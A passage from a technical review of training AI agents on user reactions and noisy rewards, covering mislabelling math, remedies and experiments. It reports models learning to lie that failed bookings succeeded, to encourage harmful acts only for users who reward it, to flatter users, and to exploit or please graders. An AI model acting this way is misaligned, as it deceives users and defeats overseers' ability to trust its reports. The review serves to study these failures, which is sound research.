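Misleading reactions don't explain the whole decline, because agents that trained only on real successes also got worse overall. About three-quarters of their examples came from airline tasks, which are easier for small models, and they seem to have improved at those while losing other skills. The airline results are the clearest evidence against the labeller. All three agents trained on true outcomes ended at 35%, while those trained on reactions ended at 6%, 0% and 0%. With so few runs, the overall gap of 13% to 4% could be chance. Among the smaller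 agents, those trained on reactions finished slightly ahead, at 15% to 13%, probably because they had trained on so little.

### How far Kongsilp's results reach

Kongsilp tested only very small models, mostly with three to five runs per condition. The shopping agents had one main skill to learn, finishing a purchase, and a few bad examples could undo it. A larger model with many skills might decline more slowly. Agents trained on true outcomes never got a second try at a failed task, while the others did, so the groups differed in retries as well as in who chose their training examples.

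The customers were also all simulated, and simulated users may be too agreeable. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models' conversations with real people and with simulated users. The models were more sycophantic than the real people but less sycophantic than the simulated users, who were highly sycophantic from their first response. Real customers may therefore thank an agent for failed work less often than Kongsilp's did. But real customers can't see a company's database either, so making the simulated ones more realistic would not solve the basic problem.

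Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a larger share of failed work among their training examples tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. This is partly circular, because an agent that has collapsed produces almost nothing but failures, which raises the share. Among the 72 runs that didn't use true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

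The first night gives better evidence, because all the agents were still about equally good. Of the 20 runs that used one of the three labellers, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never trained on anything. The comparison mixes different labellers and customers, but a later collapse can't have caused an error on the first night.

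### What people like in the moment

People may approve of the wrong things even when they can see the whole result. Some users knowingly praise a chatbot for a successful jailbreak, but people can also be sincerely pleased by answers that serve them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but also made them trust the model more.

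Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for similar patterns that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

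Written reactions were no better as a warning. Some users had Claude write their messages to partners and relatives word for word, and replied "perfect" or "I'll send this". A few who had sent such messages came back to say they had regretted it instantly. A labeller would have been right to read the first reply as approval, and only the later one showed that something had gone wrong.

The evidence is observational, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the model. They tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, so using an LLM judge does not necessarily protect against users' misplaced approval.

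### What happens when approval becomes the reward

Training on approval makes a model produce more of whatever earns approval, so when people approve of bad answers, the harm can spread beyond those answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect among real users of Meta's chatbot. The signal was the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, so a labeller had no words to misread.

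Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, then trained the chatbot on this prediction and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on at least a million live prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
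| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes turn after turn while the user was still writing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Most of the change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came from role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

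The helpfulness figures come from another reward model, not from users, so they don't prove that people found the replies less useful. But the heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it gave justified refusals lower scores. Its signal recorded users' approval without any reading errors, but still left out much of what makes an answer good.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy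 in check. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI again relied too much on approval when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it did well on standard tests, and OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial liked it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. We can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI released changes to memory and training data at the same time and called its explanation an early assessment.

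### Learning to manipulate the person who gives the feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn much worse ways to win approval than flattery. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one of their four settings, a user asks for help with a booking and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Here training rewarded the model for lying, whereas Kongsilp's agents had simply failed to make the bookings they were thanked for.

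In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up for encouragement, and the rest preferred appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and to encourage only them. Everyone else still got appropriate advice, so a check of average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

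Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned a subtler way to avoid bad feedback, which was to talk users out of booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

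Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what training on such feedback can do but not how common the feedback is. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year in which models trained on real annotators' judgements learned to mislead the annotators about facts and code. Han and colleagues saw much milder effects with real users, but their chatbot was also trained for helpfulness and safety, and hearts never made up most of its reward.

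*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result when a model advised simulated shoppers. Only the adviser could see every product's features. The true benefit was −1 if a shopper bought something that lacked a feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if the purchase was suitable. The shoppers judged the advice straight after the conversation, before finding out what they had bought. As the adviser trained on these judgements, satisfaction rose and the true benefit fell below zero. In one case the adviser told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution, when neither did.

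### Combining reactions with verified outcomes

The shoppers had judged too early, so Liang and colleagues asked for their feedback later. A language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the shopper judged the advice based on that. Satisfaction and true benefit then rose together, and the adviser learned to tell shoppers when no product met their request. In a study with real participants, advice from the model trained this way also led to better choices and higher satisfaction.

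The simulated outcome only has to be independent of what the adviser said, so that the adviser gains nothing by raising false hopes. It doesn't have to be completely accurate. Kongsilp suggests using what customers do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. Politeness doesn't affect these actions, but they may come long after the agent's work and have other causes.

When a test or a database can confirm the result, developers can put that result directly in the reward. Kongsilp recommends trusting users' reactions only where the user could check the work, and adding verified outcomes wherever they exist. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) directly tests combining reactions with verified outcomes.

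Their agent makes eight attempts at the same customer-service task with a simulated customer. A check of the final state gives each attempt 1 or 0, and comparing this with the group's average gives the outcome credit, which applies to the whole conversation. Each stretch of the agent's work between two customer messages also gets a score based on what the customer does next. Confirming, supplying requested information or ending a satisfied conversation counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging the agent or changing one's mind counts as −1, and a vague reply counts as 0. Comparing these scores with those at the same point in the other attempts gives the reaction credit. The total is

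A = A_outcome + λ · A_reaction

with λ set to 0.5, so that the verified outcome has more influence overall.

Zhao and colleagues tested models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks from three versions of the benchmark that includes τ²-bench. Each figure below is the share of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. Adding reactions raised the overall average by 5.91 points for the smaller model and 10.22 for the larger.

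| Tasks | 8B, outcome only | 8B, with reactions | 14B, outcome only | 14B, with reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine sets | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| Two telecom sets | 30.3% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| Seven other sets | 35.9% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% |

Nearly all of the larger model's improvement came from telecom, and its average gain elsewhere was less than half a point. The smaller model fell from 52.2% to 43.8% on one retail set, and the larger one fell from 69.0% to 62.3% on another. In a separate test of collaboration, the agents trained with reactions did better on most measures, but both sizes completed slightly fewer travel plans.

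The meaning of the reactions mattered. In single runs with the smaller model, the average was 39.4% with normal reaction credit and 34.7% without any. It was 32.7% when Zhao and colleagues randomised whether each reaction counted as positive or negative, 33.9% when they moved the credit by one turn, and 15.1% when they reversed the signs.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions help most where customers can see the effect of the agent's work. In telecom, customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened, whereas in other domains much of the work is out of sight. This agrees with Kongsilp's results, but it doesn't fully explain the gains. The reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks, so no telecom customer's reaction affected the reward. Perhaps the agents learned from other customers to ask for information and wait for the answer, and this helped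 most in telecom. When agents trained on outcomes alone failed, it was often because they kept trying to operate the customer's phone themselves.

The experiment also made reactions easier to use than they would be in a real product. The simulator attached a private note to each message saying what the customer was doing, and training used that note instead of a labeller's reading of the message. A labeller would misread some messages. The comparison also needs eight parallel attempts, which a live product doesn't have.

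Adding the two kinds of credit doesn't fully protect against praise for failed work either. If all eight attempts fail, they all get an outcome credit of zero, and only the reactions distinguish them. Suppose four customers confirm that they are happy and four object. The failed conversations with happy customers then get a credit of +0.5 at that point. In the smaller model's training, every attempt failed in 27.6% of the groups. A reaction may still show which failure came closer to success, but a customer who wrongly believes that the flight is cancelled will reward the agent that created that belief.

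Han and colleagues propose a stricter rule for heart reactions, counting approval only if the reply also scores well on helpfulness. For a customer-service agent, the equivalent would be to count thanks only when the database confirms the change. Thanks for failed work would then earn no reward, but the agent would also learn nothing from reactions on tasks it always fails.

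## How much mislabelling training can withstand

Developers can verify only part of an agent's work, so some of the labels they train on will be wrong. A learner can improve even when a large share of its labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random, but a small share can ruin its training if the errors reward a behaviour it can produce at will.

### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose the true reward R* is 1 for successful work and 0 for failed work, and the labeller also gives 1 or 0. FPR is its false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate, both measured against the true outcome and not against a human reading. A failure then earns FPR on average and a success earns 1 − FNR. One formula covers both:

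average reward = FPR + J · R*, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J, or Youden's index, is the average reward for successes minus the average reward for failures. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0.625 for one that marks 75% of successes and 12.5% of failures as positive.

In the simplest policy gradient method, mislabelling affects the average update only through J. An output's average reward is its true reward multiplied by J, plus the constant FPR. Adding the same constant to every output's reward doesn't change the average update, because the outputs' probabilities must still add up to 1. The average update therefore points the same way as it would with perfect labels, but is only J times as long.

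When J is small, learning is slow, because the steps shrink while the random variation in the labels stays about as large. Very roughly, finding the right direction as reliably as at a J of 1 takes 1/J² times as many labels, or four times as many at a J of 0.5. At a J of 0, successes and failures receive the same reward on average, so the labels carry no information about which is which. Below 0, failures receive more reward than successes on average, so training makes failures more common.

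On τ²-bench, before any training, Kongsilp's third labeller had a J of 0.44 on retail tasks but −0.24 on airline tasks. The samples were small, but they show how an overall error rate can hide a type of task on which the labeller is more likely to give a positive label to a failure than to a success.

### How errors slow a training run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do over a whole training run. In their simplest model, the learner produces either a good or a bad solution to a problem, and p is the probability of a bad one. With a policy gradient method that compares several outputs, p changes over time as

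dp/dt = −η · (J / s) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the step size and s is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Every other quantity on the right is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether failures become rarer or more common. If p is exactly 1, nothing changes, because a learner that never succeeds has no good outputs to reinforce, however accurate the labels are.

In this model, failures eventually disappear for any J above 0, so random errors change the speed of learning but not the end result. Learning can still take a long time, especially with false negatives. Late in training, the remaining failures shrink in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, so ten times as much training cuts them to a hundredth. With false negatives, they shrink in proportion to 1/t, so the same reduction takes a hundred times as much training.

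Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards. The model improved when J was above 0 and got worse when it was below. But training lasted only two passes through the data, and the runs with corrupted rewards did not catch up with the one that used correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that at a J of 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. False positives therefore did somewhat more damage than false negatives at the same J.

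### Why filtered fine-tuning is different

Filtered fine-tuning trains a model on whatever outputs the labeller accepts, so the quality of the training data depends on the share of failures among those outputs. J doesn't determine that share. Suppose a labeller accepts 59% of successes and 5% of failures, which gives a J of 0.54, and the learner makes 10,000 attempts.

| Learner's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of failures among accepted outputs |
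|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,180 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 25% |
| 5% | 295 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 62% |

The labeller is equally good in both rows, but the weaker learner gets much worse training data because it produces so many more failures.

For a given success rate, the mix of successes and failures among accepted examples depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, while J is the difference between them. A labeller that accepts 90% of successes and 36% of failures also has a J of 0.54, but even at a 20% success rate, 62% of the examples it accepts are failures. A labeller that accepts only 5.9% of successes and 0.5% of failures has a J of 0.054, but it produces the same mix as the labeller in the table, with a tenth as many examples. A very strict labeller can therefore suit filtered fine-tuning but be a poor source of rewards for a policy gradient method.

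A learner can still improve when 62% of its training examples are failures. Only 5% of the learner's attempts succeeded, but 38% of the accepted ones did, so a learner that reproduced this mix would succeed much more often and get cleaner data in the next round. This requires plenty of examples, and failures that are no easier to copy than successes. Kongsilp's collapsed runs met neither condition, since each began with one to three examples of stopping without a purchase.

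### Models that tolerated wrong rewards and models that did not

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the reward for a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and every right answer 0. With 40% of the problems reversed (J = 0.2), the model's score on the MATH-500 test still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training failed.

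Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were reversed. J was 0.4, so random errors should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weaker reasoning ability, and the model also did poorly with correct rewards.

In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded Qwen for phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Its score still peaked at 70.2%, before it began rechecking its work for so long that it ran out of space to answer. This makes Qwen's tolerance of mislabelling less impressive, because most of the improvement evidently didn't require knowing which answers were right. Qwen already had the ability, and almost any reward that encouraged step-by-step reasoning would lead the model to use it.

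*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods using noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 failed to transfer to Llama and OLMo models. One possible reason is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. According to figures Gupta and Joshi quote from the paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about how much of the result this contamination would explain.

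In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the wrong answers that the model itself gave most often. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did about as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even at 70%. Llama models did worse in those subjects when 50% or more were replaced, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

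J can stay above 0 even at a 70% error rate, because only one of the wrong answers to a corrupted problem earns a reward. If that answer makes up less than about 43% of the model's wrong answers, correct answers still earn more on average across all the problems than wrong ones. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, errors of this kind lowered the average score on five maths tests by 1.5 points at a 10% error rate and by 9.8 points at 100%.

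Rahman and colleagues also found that Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong answers as with right ones, which suggests that the model was memorising the answers. The models that held up better took longer to reach their highest reward, and their test scores rose with their reward. A developer who sees the share of positive labels rise quickly while scores on an independent test stay flat should therefore suspect that the learner is fitting the labels without getting better at the work.

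Earlier training can make a model more tolerant of mislabelling. Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked examples with explicit reasoning. The model could then learn from data in which 70% of the answers were wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned version made no meaningful progress.

### How accurate a judge has to be

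In *VerifyBench*, a test of how well models can tell whether an answer matches a reference answer, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, using four language models in turn as the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that judges that were at most 81% accurate left the learner worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J | Effect on the learner |
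|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

Half the answers in VerifyBench are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. All four judges have a J well above 0, so all four should have improved the learner if their errors had been random. Yan and colleagues blame a substantial bias in the weaker judges' rewards. Those judges may also have been less accurate on the learner's answers than on the benchmark.

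The two percentages are the scores of the judges on either side of a gap, and nobody tested a judge in between, so neither is a threshold. Yan and colleagues write only that weaker judges may make a model worse. The percentages also can't be compared directly with a labeller's raw agreement. The labeller in the earlier audit example agreed with people on 85 of 100 reactions, but on a balanced set it would score about 81%, the average of 75% and 87.5%.

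Yan and colleagues also tried filtered fine-tuning. A specialised maths model wrote 64 answers to each question, different judges selected which to keep, and Llama-3.1-8B was trained on each selection. Training on gpt-oss-20b's selections consistently produced a better model than training on those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.1% on VerifyBench.

Lv and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary conversation. They trained reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% on annotator-rated pairs of answers to open-ended requests for help, then used each to train a chat model. GPT-4o compared the chat models on 200 requests. The chat model trained with the 85% reward model beat the one trained with the 75% reward model by a net margin of only 4%, but it was far ahead of the one trained with the 65% reward model. Since 75% accuracy worked nearly as well as 85% here, while 81% did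 harm in Yan and colleagues' experiment, developers evidently can't predict from accuracy alone whether training will work.

### From checked answers to people's reactions

These experiments used mathematics, code, science questions, puzzles and annotators' ratings. None trained a model on labels of users' replies, so applying the results to such labels is an inference. The evidence is narrow even for reasoning tasks, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

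Training probably tolerates less mislabelling when the labels come from reactions. Qwen could improve at maths with poor rewards because it could already do so much maths. Its earlier training didn't cover whether a particular student dislikes bold text, so the labels have to supply that information.

A misread reaction is an error on a single output, but Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards for a problem together, because they expected errors on single answers to do little beyond slowing training. In a later coding study that Gupta and Joshi describe, errors on single answers did more harm than errors on whole groups of answers. Reversing the rewards for up to 15% of groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

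The tangram game is a more hopeful precedent because the model improved a great deal despite the labeller's false negatives. But the labeller made few false positives, and the players could see whether the model was right.

### Errors the learner can trigger

Random errors don't consistently reward any behaviour, so over many examples they average out. But if errors depend on some feature of the output, the learner can exploit them by producing more of that feature.

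Suppose a learner succeeds in 20% of its attempts. The labeller gives a positive label to every success, but also to any failure with a certain feature, which at first appears in 1% of outputs. The false-positive rate is then about 1% and J is about 0.99, so the labeller would look almost perfect in an audit. But an output with the feature always earns 1, while an output without it earns 0.2 on average. Training therefore makes the feature more common, which raises the false-positive rate. Once every output has the feature, every failure earns a positive label, J is 0, and the reward gives the learner no incentive to drop the feature.

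Gupta and Joshi report that, in controlled arithmetic experiments, the damage from wrongly rewarding a feature depended on how often the learner produced it at first and how much more reward it earned than ordinary outputs. One such error left the learner with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. Another left it at 64.3%. A third rewarded the feature only half the time, and the learner didn't exploit it because the advantage was too small.

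Learners also find such errors when researchers have not planted them. In one experiment in the review, five of ten training runs collapsed on maths problems, mostly because the learner began giving empty answers, which the judge accepted. These shortcuts add the most reward when the learner rarely solves problems correctly, so a weak learner on hard tasks has more to gain from them, provided it can produce them.

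When labels are based on people's reactions, an agent can exploit the labeller's errors or the person's. It can learn to fail in a way that draws a polite goodbye, which the labeller mistakes for approval, or to claim a success that the customer can't check. Cursor's model found similar errors in the rules around the reward. In each case, the false-positive rate before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

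Labelling good answers as bad usually does less harm than the reverse, but a learner can still adapt to it. Gupta and Joshi describe a learner that switched to Chinese because the checker was rejecting English answers. A labeller that treats every follow-up request as a complaint could teach an assistant to avoid answers that invite another question, even when the user would have welcomed such an answer.

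### Learning what the grader wants

In the arithmetic example, the learner has to produce the feature by chance before training can reinforce it. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for it directly. Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or its user, because both normally lead to the same behaviour. If a model learns that its grader prefers a certain style of code and adopts it, it may have inferred that the user would like that style too. The researchers therefore gave the model conflicting beliefs by training it on artificial documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. The model's behaviour then indicated whose wishes it put first.

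They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. The run did not use labelled reactions, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn to please a labeller in the same way. But it gives developers a reason not to assume that a learner will miss a labeller's mistakes.

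### Which errors abstaining can remove

Abstaining works best on random errors. If a reaction is so unclear that the labeller can only guess, successes and failures get positive labels equally often, so the guesses add variation to training but no information. Abstaining removes that variation by giving a reward of 0 instead.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) built a gradual version of this for simple grid worlds and simulated robots in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*. A language model compared pairs of successive moments and judged which was closer to the goal. A second model learned scores from these comparisons, and the reward was the change in score between the two moments. When repeated comparisons disagreed, the two scores moved closer together and the reward shrank towards 0. With the stronger language models, this reward usually worked as well as or better than rewarding the score itself.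 When the weaker models compared each pair only once, every method failed on the grids with locked doors, where the weakest model got only 54% to 58% of comparisons right.

Disagreement between a model's repeated labels reveals only the errors it makes inconsistently. If a labeller always reads a polite goodbye as approval, its labels will all agree and majority voting can't correct them. Abstaining can also reward a learner for obscuring its failures. If complaints score −1 and unclear reactions score 0, a learner that is likely to fail will score higher by leaving the user unsure what happened.

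A confidence threshold has a similar limit, because it removes only the errors that the labeller makes with low confidence. A threshold of 0.9 would have kept Kongsilp's labels for both the loafers customer and the customer who wrongly believed their flights were cancelled.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrected labels instead of discarding them. The labels marked whether each step of a maths solution was correct. In the first stage, an LLM judge looked for false positives, where a wrong step had earned credit because the solution later corrected it. In the second, the researchers trained a reward model on the labels, replaced any label that differed from the model's score by more than a threshold, and trained again. The average F1 for finding faulty steps rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the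 second.

Xie and colleagues removed a common systematic error before replacing labels, because replacing a label is safe only if the model is more likely to be right than the label. A reward model trained on thousands of mislabelled goodbyes would also score goodbyes highly, so its scores would agree with the wrong labels.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the error rates, they can adjust the reward so that it is right on average:

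corrected reward = (label − FPR) / J

With a false-positive rate of 12.5% and a J of 0.625, the correction turns a positive label into a reward of 1.4 and a negative label into a reward of −0.2. A success gets a positive label 75% of the time, so it earns 0.75 × 1.4 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 1 on average. A failure earns 0.125 × 1.4 − 0.875 × 0.2, or 0 on average. Individual rewards can still be wrong. When J is close to 0, the corrected rewards become so large that training is unstable.

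Correcting rewards with the same error rates for every output achieves little in a plain policy gradient method. It shifts and scales all the rewards equally, which on average has the same effect as a larger step size. The correction is more useful when error rates differ between groups of outputs. With Kongsilp's figures, it would enlarge the rewards for retail tasks and reverse those for airline tasks, where J was negative.

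*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate error rates for each answer. It keeps correct labels for 5% of the training data and uses a small network to predict how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong. Training adjusts these predictions until the other labels, once corrected for the predicted errors, resemble the known correct labels on similar answers. A reward model then learns from the data with a loss that allows for the predicted errors.

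To test this, they flipped labels artificially, at rates that varied from one answer to another. On one dataset, the reward model's R², the share of variation in the correct labels that it explains, was 0.34 when the correction used separate error rates for different answers and 0.10 when it used a single rate. Without correction it was −0.19, worse than always predicting the average. Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 on HarmBench, a safety test, when trained with the corrected reward model and 0.67 when trained with the uncorrected one.

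Real errors may be harder to correct. In the studies Gupta and Joshi review, correcting for the errors of real maths checkers improved results by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. When the wrong labels matched the model's own typical mistakes, one correction method failed even when it used the true error rates. Neither of the main methods they cover has been tested on errors that the learner could exploit.

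### What a small clean set can and cannot do

A clean set for reactions should record whether the work succeeded, because having people label the messages would show only where the model misread them. A few hundred such cases for each type of task would also show which types have a negative J.

Occasional clean rewards may not be enough to counter an error that the learner can trigger. In the arithmetic experiments, researchers alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every ten steps let learners that had stalled keep improving slowly. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the learner kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker.

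Fixing the checker works better but doesn't last. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a judge on inputs that had fooled it, which prevented all eight of the observed collapses caused by false positives. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

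They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the learner's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward. With labelled reactions, that means regularly checking whether recent work that users praised succeeded. If more of the praised work has failed than before, the learner may have found an error it can exploit, even if the labeller still agrees with human readers as often as it did.
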